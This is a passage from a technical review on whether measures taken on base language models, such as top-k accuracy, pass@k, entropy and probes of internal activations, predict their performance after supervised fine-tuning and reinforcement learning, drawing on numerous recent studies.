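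In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, SFT on detailed reasoning promoted low-ranked tokens but still raised the average mathematics score from 27.7 to 49.8. RL raised it to 53.8. On tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation, the average fell from 45.7 to 21.1 after SFT but rose to 53.2 after RL. SFT can therefore teach a task even when it promotes tokens that ranked low in the base model, but promoting many of them may damage other abilities.

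## Tests of top-k accuracy and pass@k as predictors

A team choosing a base model needs a measure it can take before fine-tuning. It can't use base ranks, because computing them requires the fine-tuned model's answers. Several studies from 2026 measured models first and looked at performance afterwards, testing repeated sampling more directly than token ranks.

### Eighty statistics from expert solutions

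Patel and colleagues ran the broadest test of token measures. They gave 18 models worked solutions to problems from six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. Three strong open models served as the "experts" who wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept the wrong solutions too. For each of the 18 models, they computed ten quantities from its predictions over the last 1,000 tokens of a solution. These included cross-entropy, entropy, the reference token's rank, and top-k accuracy for k = 1, 2, 3 and 5.

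They then averaged each quantity in eight ways, which gave 80 statistics. One average weights all tokens equally, and others give more weight to rare tokens, common tokens or positions where the model is uncertain. In the earlier example, ordinary top-1 accuracy was 75% because the model missed only "Canberra". If that rare word has a weight of 1 and the other three tokens have weights of 0.2 each, weighted top-1 accuracy is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%.

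The table shows how well different predictors ranked the 18 models by benchmark accuracy:

| Predictor | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge, an earlier method that weights the loss by an expert model's probabilities | 0.33 |
| One chosen statistic | 0.54 |
| Combination of three statistics | 0.78 |
| Learned combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

Patel and colleagues chose or fitted each of the last three predictors on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 15 ways of splitting the six. They used only 60% of the models for the fitting but tested on all of them.

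When only one statistic was allowed, the choice was usually top-1 accuracy weighted towards rare tokens. Top-1 accuracy may therefore be more useful than its reputation suggests, provided easy tokens count for less. The two statistics that appeared most often in combinations of three were top-5 accuracy weighted towards common tokens and entropy weighted towards the positions where it was highest. No single statistic worked well everywhere. Even when chosen with all the benchmark scores available, the best one averaged only 0.62, while the best combination of three reached 0.88.

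These correlations don't show whether a base model's top-k accuracy predicts its performance after fine-tuning. All 18 models had already been post-trained, and Patel and colleagues compared each model's statistics with the same model's accuracy. Using post-trained models may also have made general-text loss look like a weaker predictor, since that loss tends to underrate instruction-tuned models.

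The learned combination had another advantage over the losses because Patel and colleagues fitted it to the accuracy of about 11 of the 18 models on four other benchmarks. Models that do well on one hard reasoning benchmark usually do well on others, so part of the rise from 0.36 to 0.81 may come from learning which models are strong in general.

### Top-5 accuracy in very small models

In another experiment, which used only base models, Patel and colleagues wanted to rank 25 pretraining datasets by how well a 1-billion-parameter model trained on each would do on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They scored models with 4 to 90 million parameters on solutions written by Llama-3.3-70B, instead of testing the larger models.

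Top-5 accuracy weighted towards common tokens ordered more than 85% of the dataset pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the large models' training compute. Testing the small models on the benchmarks themselves took more than a tenth of the large models' training compute to do as well. A 4-million-parameter model answers most benchmark questions at about chance level, but its training data already affects how highly it ranks an expert's next words.

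This was the best of the 80 statistics for the task, chosen after the results were known, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic. It is still good evidence that a tiny model's top-5 accuracy is informative about a much larger model. Patel and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of these models, though, so the result concerns how good a base model will be, not how it will respond to fine-tuning.

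They also used the statistics to make forecasts for a single model, OLMo-3-7B. From checkpoints in the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted its accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million with a typical error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss. In a separate test, they extrapolated the statistics themselves during post-training. Each forecast stays within one stage of training, whereas a team choosing a base model has to predict performance after post-training from measurements taken before it.

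### Top-16 membership and gains from RL

A more direct test is to measure the ranks of solution tokens, train the model, and see whether better ranks led to better results. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) did this for individual problems across 18 post-training runs, most of them RL runs that other groups had released. Ten runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model, and eight from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from another model's reasoning.

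Duan focused on competition problems that the starting model solved in at most 25 of 256 attempts, or about 10%. For each starting model, Duan took correct solutions from a larger model in the same family and counted how many of their tokens fell outside the starting model's top 16. If the candidate-set hypothesis holds, models should improve less on problems with many such tokens. The table shows how this count and other measures correlate with the average improvement over all the runs.

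| Measure before post-training | Distilled model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Solution tokens outside the top 16 | −0.51 | −0.10 |
| Log-probability of the least likely solution token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Log-probability of the whole solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Trimmed average log-probability per token | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Larger model's success rate | 0.52 | 0.45 |

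The top-16 count was nearly the best predictor for the distilled model but the worst for the base model, where its 95% confidence interval (−0.24 to 0.05) includes zero. Solution length may explain part of the distilled model's result, because a longer solution has more chances to include a low-ranked token. Length alone had a correlation of −0.36 with improvement in that model.

The trimmed average leaves out the most and least likely 5% of tokens. In the distilled model, it was a much weaker predictor than the least likely token, as one would expect if a few deciding tokens matter more than the rest. But the two were almost equally good predictors in the base model, which is the model that matters when choosing what to fine-tune.

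Duan ruled out randomness in the effects of RL as the explanation for these weak correlations by checking how well different runs agreed. Runs from the same starting model mostly improved the same problems, so a perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of about 0.95 for the distilled model and 0.91 for the base model. The best measures captured only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation, respectively.

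Predicting one new run is harder than predicting the average of many. Duan used the other runs to choose the best measure of the starting model, and its correlation with the new run's improvements was 0.36 for the distilled model and 0.17 for the base model. The improvements in a single earlier run by a different group were better predictors, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34. A team working with a popular model could therefore learn more from an existing RL checkpoint than from the model's token probabilities. A new base model has no such checkpoint, and results from another model would help little, since improvements in the two starting models had a correlation of only 0.25.

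Final accuracy is easier to predict than improvement. The best measures captured 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final accuracy. Among problems that the distilled model already solved more than half the time, its initial success rate had a correlation of 0.90 with final accuracy. The correlation with improvement was −0.79, because there was little room left to improve. Teams mostly care about final accuracy when choosing among base models and about improvement when choosing training problems.

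Duan's test compares different problems for one model. A measure that fails this test could still rank different models correctly, because a model's average over hundreds of problems is much more stable than its result on one.

### Pass@k before and after RL

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) directly compared base checkpoints on pass@k. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, applied GRPO to checkpoints along the way, and measured pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 on grade-school and competition mathematics before and after RL. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k after it.

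RL worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of the grade-school problems on one attempt, and RL raised this to about 18%. Even a 2% success rate can give RL right answers to reinforce. If every problem had that success rate, about 15% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one.

Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed to improve the model under some random seeds, and the main results exclude those runs. Since runs with different seeds shared the same base checkpoint, its pass@k couldn't have predicted which of them would fail.

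Later checkpoints had also seen more pretraining data, so their loss should have been lower too. The chess experiments showed that loss predicts performance after RL well in this kind of comparison. Bansal and colleagues' results therefore support pass@k as a predictor, but they don't show that it is better than perplexity.

Pass@k also predicted a model's final performance better than it predicted the model's improvement. On competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model started and finished higher than the 1-billion-parameter model, but it gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining led to much larger gains.

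### Checkpoints with similar pass@1

Pass@k can add information to pass@1 because a model's successes may be spread evenly over problems or concentrated in some of them. Suppose one model solves every problem in half its attempts, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 32 the first model's pass@k is almost 100% and the second's is still 50%. The first model could learn something about every problem from its own attempts.

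*Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) found a less extreme version of this in robot control models trained to imitate demonstrations of simulated tasks, such as threading and tidying a mug. The researchers measured pass@k by running a model k times from the same starting position. As training continued, pass@k for large k peaked and began to fall while pass@1 was still rising. The models were becoming more reliable from easy starting positions and losing their occasional successes from hard ones.

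Sun and colleagues compared the final checkpoint with an earlier one that had similar pass@1 but higher pass@k at large k. They let each checkpoint generate the same number of runs, added the successful ones to the original demonstrations, and trained a new model on the result:

| Task | pass@1, from earlier checkpoint | pass@1, from final checkpoint | pass@32, from earlier checkpoint | pass@32, from final checkpoint |
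|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threading | 37.1% | 32.1% | 88.6% | 81.2% |
| Mug cleanup | 55.8% | 50.2% | 91.4% | 86.6% |

The earlier checkpoint also did better after two kinds of RL and after SFT on a separate set of household tasks. In SFT, both checkpoints learned from identical demonstrations, so a wider range of self-generated successes can't explain the difference. High pass@k may therefore correlate with some other property that makes a model easier to train.

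Sun and colleagues warn that pass@k at large k doesn't rank all checkpoints correctly. Much earlier checkpoints had lower pass@1, and whether they did better after RL depended on the task and on how long RL ran. On some tasks, such a checkpoint overtook the others after enough RL. Pass@k was most useful for choosing between checkpoints that were about equally reliable.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The robots in the single-task experiments learned from only 200 demonstrations, repeated many times. That resembles long SFT on a small dataset more than pretraining on web text. Sun and colleagues also found signs that the later checkpoints were overfitting.

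### Too much SFT before RL

Language models can show the same conflict between pass@1 and large-k pass@k. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, an open base model for programming, on 5,000 problems with worked solutions. They saved checkpoints after 1 to 5.8 epochs and trained each for 400 steps with GRPO. They repeated the whole experiment with three random seeds and tested the models on 40 programming problems.

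| Epochs of SFT | pass@1 before RL | pass@10 before RL | pass@64 before RL | Entropy before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 66.3% | 93.2% | 0.227 | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 66.0% | 90.1% | 0.163 | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 65.5% | 90.7% | 0.156 | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 67.5% | 90.2% | 0.171 | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 70.0% | 89.7% | 0.120 | 48.1% |

The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 was the worst one for RL. Across the 15 combinations of checkpoint and seed, the rank correlation with the best result during RL was −0.75 for pass@1, −0.54 for pass@10 and +0.57 for pass@64.

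These correlations are less informative than they would be with 15 independent observations, because all 15 come from one base model and the length of SFT drives most of the variation. Anything that rises or falls steadily during SFT will therefore correlate strongly with the outcome. Pass@64 also varied by only 3.5 points between checkpoints, equivalent to fewer than two of the 40 problems.

The size of the reversal also depends on when and how you measure the result. The table shows the highest score during RL, estimated from 20 samples per problem. With 128 samples per problem, Aphale and Liu found that pass@10 after RL ranged only from 55.3% to 64.3%. The checkpoint with 1.9 epochs of SFT scored highest, and all five checkpoints scored lower than before RL.

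Aphale and Liu cite a larger study by Kang and colleagues (2025), in which pass@64 and a measure of generalization loss together accounted for 94% of the variation in results after RL. Pass@1 was again a much weaker predictor.

### Entropy as a warning sign

Aphale and Liu attribute the failures to low entropy. They found a correlation of +0.69 between the entropy of the model's prediction at the point where an answer begins and the best result during RL. A measurement taken ten steps into RL had a correlation of +0.82.

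Their explanation is that long SFT makes a model's answers too alike. GRPO compares the answers within a group, so it learns nothing when all of them are right or all of them are wrong. For a problem with success rate p and groups of g answers, this happens with probability

(1 − p)^g + p^g.

At a success rate of 8.3%, half of all groups of eight contain no successes and are therefore useless. In one run, the success rate of the checkpoint with the most SFT fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2% at step 200, when 85% of its groups would have been useless.

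A shortage of useful groups better explains why the model had trouble recovering than why it got worse. The checkpoint started RL with a pass@1 of 18.7%, the highest of the five and well above the threshold, so the shortage is unlikely to have started the decline.

The second base model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, behaved differently. Its four checkpoints had a pass@1 between 35% and 41%, and all of them improved slightly with RL. Pass@10 before RL ranked them in the same order as pass@10 afterwards. The checkpoint with the highest entropy finished last, though the range was only about four points.

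Raising entropy artificially didn't help either. Aphale and Liu applied label smoothing, which trains a model to give a little probability to every token, to the Qwen checkpoint with the most SFT. Its pass@1 before RL rose to 60%, but its best pass@10 during RL was 21.4%, the lowest in the study. As in the pretraining experiments with high-entropy objectives, spreading probability more widely didn't help when much of it went to bad tokens. Low entropy may be a useful warning after long SFT, but high entropy is weak evidence that RL will work.

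### Counting the groups that contain a success

Pass@k doesn't account for how long RL will run. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, propose a measure that does. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games with obstacles such as a locked chest. A key usually opens the chest, but it fails one time in five by chance. In a few games the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. The player sees the same failure message in both cases. If 5% of locks change, the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

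By controlling how often the training games showed this switch, the researchers controlled how often the base model would try it. They then trained the models with GRPO. If one attempt at a problem makes the switch and wins with probability q, a group of N attempts includes at least one such success with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N.

This is pass@N for the new behaviour. Adding it up over every group in the planned run gives the expected number of successful groups.

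That count predicted which of 400 runs learned to switch. About one in ten runs learned it when the count was 10, half when it was 35, and nine in ten when it was 80. Runs usually learned to switch at all nine test obstacles or at none. Of 210 runs with rare switches, 138 learned it at none and 53 at all nine.

The count explains why the total number of attempts is a poor predictor. With 102,400 attempts in total, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4 or 16. Only 1 of 10 learned it with groups of 256, which leave 400 problems. If 5% of those problems have a changed lock, only about 20 groups can contain a successful switch, however large each group is. Showing the same 400 problems eight times raised the result to 10 of 10.

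A longer run can also let RL learn an ability that seems out of reach. When the switch appeared in only one in 232 of the relevant decisions in the training games, no run learned it with the standard budget. RL reduced the small probability that the base model gave to the switch, because it kept rewarding successes with the key. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count.

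The threshold of 35 applies only to this game and training method. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimizer doubled or tripled it. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and the researchers could calculate q exactly because they had designed the game. With an ordinary language model, an evaluator would have to estimate q from samples, which is hardest when success is rare. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues looked at OLMo-3-7B as a more realistic test, but it couldn't play whole games reliably enough for them to try RL.

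### Telling good answers from bad

Pass@k requires answers that a program can check and a base model that can attempt the task. Both conditions are hard to meet for open-ended requests, such as those for medical advice. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether base models can choose the better of two answers. One answer meets every item on a checklist, and the other, of similar length, fails one to five items. A separate model wrote the answers, and another checked them. The test has 28,683 pairs in four areas: medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing.

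Scores on this test correlated above 0.9 with how the instruction-tuned versions of the same models performed on the corresponding open-ended benchmarks. Accuracy on common knowledge tests correlated only weakly with performance on the medical benchmark. A model might be able to recognise a good answer before it can write one, and it would then have less to learn from fine-tuning.

However, the models ranged from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and larger ones generally scored higher on the test, so the correlation may not hold among models of similar size. The smallest models may also have had trouble with the format, since Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B averaged 41% and 45% on the easiest pairs, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

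Li and colleagues also trained three of the base models with RL on medical questions. Qwen2.5-14B finished first, Qwen3-4B second and Qwen2.5-7B last, as their scores had predicted. It is encouraging that the scores correctly placed Qwen3-4B above a larger model, but a random ranking of three models would be right one time in six.

### Agent tasks for base models

In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had base models attempt complete agent tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug in a software project. Base models rarely start such work properly on their own, so the researchers wrote the task as a log for the model to continue and supplied the first three steps from another model's attempt. These steps showed how to use the tools without revealing the fix. The researchers gave the model one hint if it tried to submit without changing anything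 or kept repeating an action.

They then gave four of the base models the same SFT on 70,000 examples:

| Base model | pass@1 before SFT | pass@8 before SFT | pass@1 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 46.6% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| Gemma4-26B | 7.1% | 23.0% | 18.7% |

The models' order stayed the same after SFT, but with only four models this is weak evidence, and Qin and colleagues call the result only a consistency check. Pass@1 and pass@8 gave the same ranking, so the experiment can't show which is the better predictor. SFT improved the two weakest models by about 12 points and the two strongest by only about 3. One possible reason is that the weaker models had more trouble with the form of the task, which SFT can teach quickly.

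Base models with similar pass@1 can score very differently after their developers post-train them. MiMo-V2.5 had a pass@1 of 37.7% as a base model, only slightly above Qwen3.5-35B. The released post-trained versions scored 74.0% and 49.4%, respectively. These scores come from a different test setup than the base models' scores, and the developers used different post-training recipes, so the gap may reflect better post-training as much as a better base model.

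On 100 of the tasks, changing the log from JSON, a strict data format, to the format the researchers chose raised Qwen3.5-35B's pass@1 from 4% to 33%. A low pass@k can therefore mean that the test is badly suited to base models. Format also affected Duan's mathematics runs. On many problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often failed to finish with an answer in the required form, and RL improved its score partly by correcting that.

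### Predicting SFT and RL

There is little evidence that these measures predict performance after SFT. Pass@k ranked four models correctly on agent tasks, and among robot checkpoints with similar pass@1, the one with higher large-k pass@k did better after SFT. No study in this group compared different base models' top-k accuracy with their performance after SFT. In theory, measures computed along a reference solution have an advantage, because they can distinguish between models whose pass@k is zero.

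Pass@k has more support as a predictor of RL results. It predicted them when checkpoints differed widely in ability, and it separated robot checkpoints with similar pass@1 scores. At small k, it misranked checkpoints that differed mainly in how much SFT they had received. Top-16 membership predicted fairly well which problems would improve in a distilled model, but did so poorly in a base model.

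The natural choice of k for RL is the number of attempts in a group, since pass@k is then the share of groups with at least one success. But this still counts problems that the model always solves, and the model learns nothing from those. Suppose one model solves each problem 5% of the time, and another always solves 34% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@8 of about 34%. Nearly all of the first model's successful groups also contain wrong answers, which GRPO needs for comparison, but none of the second model's do. Subtracting the share of groups in which every answer is right fixes this. For each problem, that share is p^g, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt and g is the group size.

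The planned length of training then determines how low pass@k can be. If a task needed 35 successful groups of eight attempts, as the puzzle game roughly did, training would require about 35,000 attempts at a success rate of one in 1,000 and about 3.5 million at one in 100,000.

Rare successes are also hard to measure. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in 1,000, its pass@64 is 6%. An evaluator who draws 128 samples will see no success 88% of the time and estimate pass@64 as zero. If one sample succeeds, the estimate is 50%. These errors average out over many problems, but a 40-problem test may be too noisy to distinguish similar checkpoints.

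Lucky guesses raise pass@k more as k grows. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@256 of 23%. An evaluator can estimate this effect by grading each problem's samples against the answers to other problems, since any match must be luck. A reward based on the final answer also scores a lucky guess the same as a good solution, so RL may reinforce the reasoning that preceded the guess.

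A genuine success can also come from the wrong method. In the puzzle game, a model that never switched from the key to the new tool would still win most games, so its overall pass@k would be high. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the outcome because they counted only wins that used the new tool.

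## Abilities that output scores miss and abilities that fine-tuning adds

A base model can hold information without giving the answer much probability, so fine-tuning might bring out an answer that the model almost never produced before. A model can also predict every token of a fact in its training text and still fail to answer a question about that fact after fine-tuning. When fine-tuning succeeds, the examples may have taught the ability from scratch, and a score taken before fine-tuning can't show whether they did.

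### Facts that a model almost never produces

Some facts show up much more clearly in a model's internal activations than in its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference by pairing right answers with wrong ones and counting how often the right one scored higher. Some scores used the model's output probabilities, and another came from a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input.

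The study tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. It sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it wasn't among them. The probe was trained on other questions, so it couldn't have learned the tested facts from that training.

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores to four of the answers:

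| Answer | Probability of producing it | Model's probability that it is true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked it first.

The probe detected more knowledge than any output score did for all three models and all four kinds of question. It detected 40% more on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. All 1,000 samples were wrong on 56% of the questions. On 9% of the questions, all the samples were wrong but the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. That share drops to 7.2% if the right answer must also have an output probability below 1%.

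If an answer is missing from 1,000 samples, its probability is most likely below 0.3%. RL with eight samples per question would then find it in fewer than 3% of those groups of eight. Pass@k and top-k membership would both suggest that the model doesn't know the answer.

The probe seems to have learned more than which answers are likely. Its positive training examples were answers the model gave under greedy decoding, and a probe that relied on likelihood would have ranked the unsampled answers low.

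Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question. In every setting, they found more knowledge by asking the model whether a proposed answer was true than by measuring the probability that it would produce that answer. A different prompt can therefore bring out some of the hidden knowledge. They didn't fine-tune the models, so it is unclear how much of the rest could emerge through training.

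### What a correct probe leaves open

A probe can be right on questions the model gets wrong even when the model's output scores contain the same information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a simple example with two possible answers, called X and Y here. The model always gives X a logit of 0. It gives Y a logit of −1 when Y is right and −2 when X is right.

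The model always answers X, but Y's probability is 27% when Y is right and 12% when it is wrong. Y ranks second either way, so you can tell which answer is right from the probabilities but not from the ranks. Fine-tuning would only have to add 1.5 to Y's logit on every question to make the model right every time.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tested how often probes and outputs disagree in Pythia-1.4B. Each prompt paired six names with six tasks, added distracting text, and then asked for the task paired with one name. They ran 400 trials at each checkpoint. Between step 1,000 and step 143,000, wrong answers fell from 330 to 272, but cases where the probe was right and the model assigned the correct task a probability below one in six rose from 64 to 147.

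One test compared two classifiers to see whether the outputs had lost information present in the model's final internal state. One classifier was trained on that internal state and the other on the model's output scores for the 25 possible tasks. On examples the last checkpoint got wrong, the internal-state classifier was right 14% of the time and the output-score classifier 18%. A more sensitive comparison also found no clear difference. In this test, the full set of output scores was about as informative as the final internal state, even though the model's first choice was wrong. The test used one model and few examples, so it could have missed a modest difference.

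In a further experiment, Ravulapalli and Chadha showed that the model could use the information the probe found. They nudged the activations away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, which raised accuracy across all 400 trials from 32.3% to 75.3% at the last checkpoint but lowered it slightly at step 8,000. The task depends on facts in the prompt, so we may not learn much from it about facts stored in the weights.

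### Answers that pruning pushed down the list

Pruning removes some of a trained model's weights so that it takes less compute to run. It is convenient for studying missing answers because researchers can check which answers were available in the unpruned model. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested the pruned model on questions in nine languages.

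| | Unpruned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Right under greedy decoding | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| Right in at least one of 10 samples | 57.0% | 56.3% |

The pruned model got 560 questions wrong under greedy decoding, but with ten samples per question it recovered the right answer to 30.2% of them. Sampling recovers some of any model's failures, so this rate should be compared with the unpruned model's recovery rate on its own failures. Over five random seeds, the pruned model recovered 31.4% of its failures and the unpruned model recovered 19.5%.

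The unpruned model also failed more than half the questions, so pruning probably didn't cause most of the 560 failures. For a cleaner test, Wen and colleagues looked at questions that the unpruned model had answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice. For 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model could no longer produce the answer but still picked it from four options. Some of these were lucky guesses, since a model that had lost the answer would still pick it a quarter of the time by chance.

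In these cases, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5, compared with 17 on questions that the unpruned model had failed. One solved example in the prompt cut the accuracy lost to pruning from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. Ten samples recovered 59% of the failures under greedy decoding in Swahili, but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu.

This pattern fits the candidate-set hypothesis, but Wen and colleagues changed only the decoding and the prompt, and didn't fine-tune the pruned model. An answer that pruning pushed down to third place may also be easier to restore than one the base model never ranked first.

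### Memorised facts that fine-tuning could not extract

A model can predict tokens almost perfectly and still fail almost completely after fine-tuning. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They pretrained small models on these biographies alone, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the other half.

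A model that had seen one biography per person predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy when given the biography up to that point. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it answered questions about them almost perfectly, but answered only 9.7% of questions about the others correctly. Most of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name in the biographies. Using a larger model, more passes through the biographies or many other fine-tuning settings made little difference.

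Varying the pretraining text made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe reading the activations just after the person's name predicted the employer about 1% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy stayed at about 2% or less until just before the employer appeared, then jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, so it doesn't recall the employer when a question supplies only the name. In the model trained on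 five shuffled wordings of each biography, the probe could predict almost every detail from the name alone.

Top-1 accuracy and top-k membership therefore depend on the text used to measure them. The model ranked the employer first in the familiar biography, but the name alone barely helped it predict the employer. An evaluator could have found the problem without fine-tuning by testing the model on the same facts, reworded to mention only the name and the employer.

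Real pretraining data is less extreme, since it usually describes well-known people in many ways. This variety may also help with obscure people. When only some of the invented people had varied biographies, accuracy also rose for those with only one biography. Including questions and answers about half the people in pretraining, instead of leaving them for fine-tuning, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%.

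Allen-Zhu and Li note that another group later confirmed the main result with Llama-7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. They also report similar results from their own tests with data on 20 million people and a 1-billion-parameter model. However, *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) points out that controlled studies disagree about how much rewording helps, and that the main ones tested only simple biographical facts.

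The fine-tuning data matters too. In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) prove that fine-tuning can let a very simple model recall facts from pretraining that the fine-tuning data doesn't include. But the data must cover enough of the ways pretraining expressed each relation, such as "was born in" and "came from". If it covers too few, the facts stay in the weights but the model can't retrieve them. If fine-tuning fails, the cause could therefore be that the examples were too uniform.

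### Skills that short fine-tuning did not add

A base model may have no usable ability for fine-tuning to bring out. Allen-Zhu (2025), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least 1 trillion tokens each, and tested them on a short puzzle. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then introduces three more and states only whose birth year each of them shares. The model must complete a sentence with the birth year of one of the later three, without writing out any steps.

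Nearly every model scored within five points of 33%, the accuracy expected from guessing among the three years. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. When the prompt stated the requested person's birth year directly and didn't include the unrelated text, every model was right at least 99% of the time.

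Guessing would still give a high pass@k, as on a multiple-choice question, because ten random picks include the right year 98% of the time. Fine-tuning would have to teach the model how to choose the right year.

Allen-Zhu didn't fine-tune these models but summarises two earlier studies in the same series that provide the evidence about fine-tuning. In one, a model pretrained only on error-free mathematical solutions had not learned to correct mistakes. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights didn't teach it to do so, and neither did fine-tuning the whole model, unless that training lasted about as long as pretraining. In the other, models that could recall facts did poorly at comparing or classifying them unless they first wrote the facts down.

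These results show that fine-tuning may need far more data than a short run provides to add a skill, not that it can never add one. A team may also be able to work around the missing skill. Fine-tuning could teach a model to write down who shares a birth year with whom, which would turn the puzzle into two easy questions. The model would then give the right answer, though it would not have learned to solve the puzzle without writing down that step.

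Much of what looks like new ability may come from familiarity with the task. Published scores for fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27 points higher than the base model's. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave all the models the same brief training before testing, as in the train-before-test experiments, but with RL instead of SFT. They first trained each model on one problem with a known answer. They then trained it on the benchmark questions without their answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts.

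After this preparation, the base model nearly matched most of the fine-tuned versions. A model can't learn competition mathematics from one labelled problem, so the gain must have come largely from what the base model could already do. Models did about equally well on questions held out from the training, which suggests that training on the test questions did not inflate the scores much.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept its lead. Its SFT used a stronger model's solutions, which may have taught it something that the base model couldn't reach through its own attempts.

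### Starting score and rate of learning

A base model can start behind after a little fine-tuning and overtake another as the fine-tuning continues. *No Second Run* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI, describes this with a fitted line:

score = b + k · log₁₀(N/N₀),

where N is the number of fine-tuning steps, N₀ is the step of the first measured checkpoint, b is the fitted score at that checkpoint, and k is the gain from ten times as much fine-tuning. At k = 8.6, a ten-point gain takes about 15 times as much training. At k = 3.3, it takes about 1,000 times as much.

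The team compared its own base model, 801-30B-A3B, with Qwen3-30B-A3B on a test of calling software tools (BFCL) and a test of fixing software (SWE-bench Pro):

| Test and base model | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Gain per tenfold increase (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 801 | 31.3 | 48.7 | 8.6 |
| BFCL, Qwen3 | 40.0 | 46.3 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro, 801 | 27.0 | 43.4 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3 | 0 | 8.8 | 5.0 |

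On BFCL, a team that stopped at the first checkpoint, step 55, would have chosen Qwen3, but by step 697 the other model scored higher. The fitted rates are only a rough guide, because lines that start at the two models' first scores and rise at these rates wouldn't cross until about step 2,400. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3 scored zero at its first three checkpoints, which could hide progress in the same way exact match does.

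Faster improvement during fine-tuning doesn't show whether fine-tuning is revealing an ability the model already had or teaching it a new one. The new model's pretraining included many records of AI agents fixing software, which probably explains much of its early lead on SWE-bench Pro. Its faster learning could come from the same records or from a more general difference between the models. The comparison also covers only two base models.

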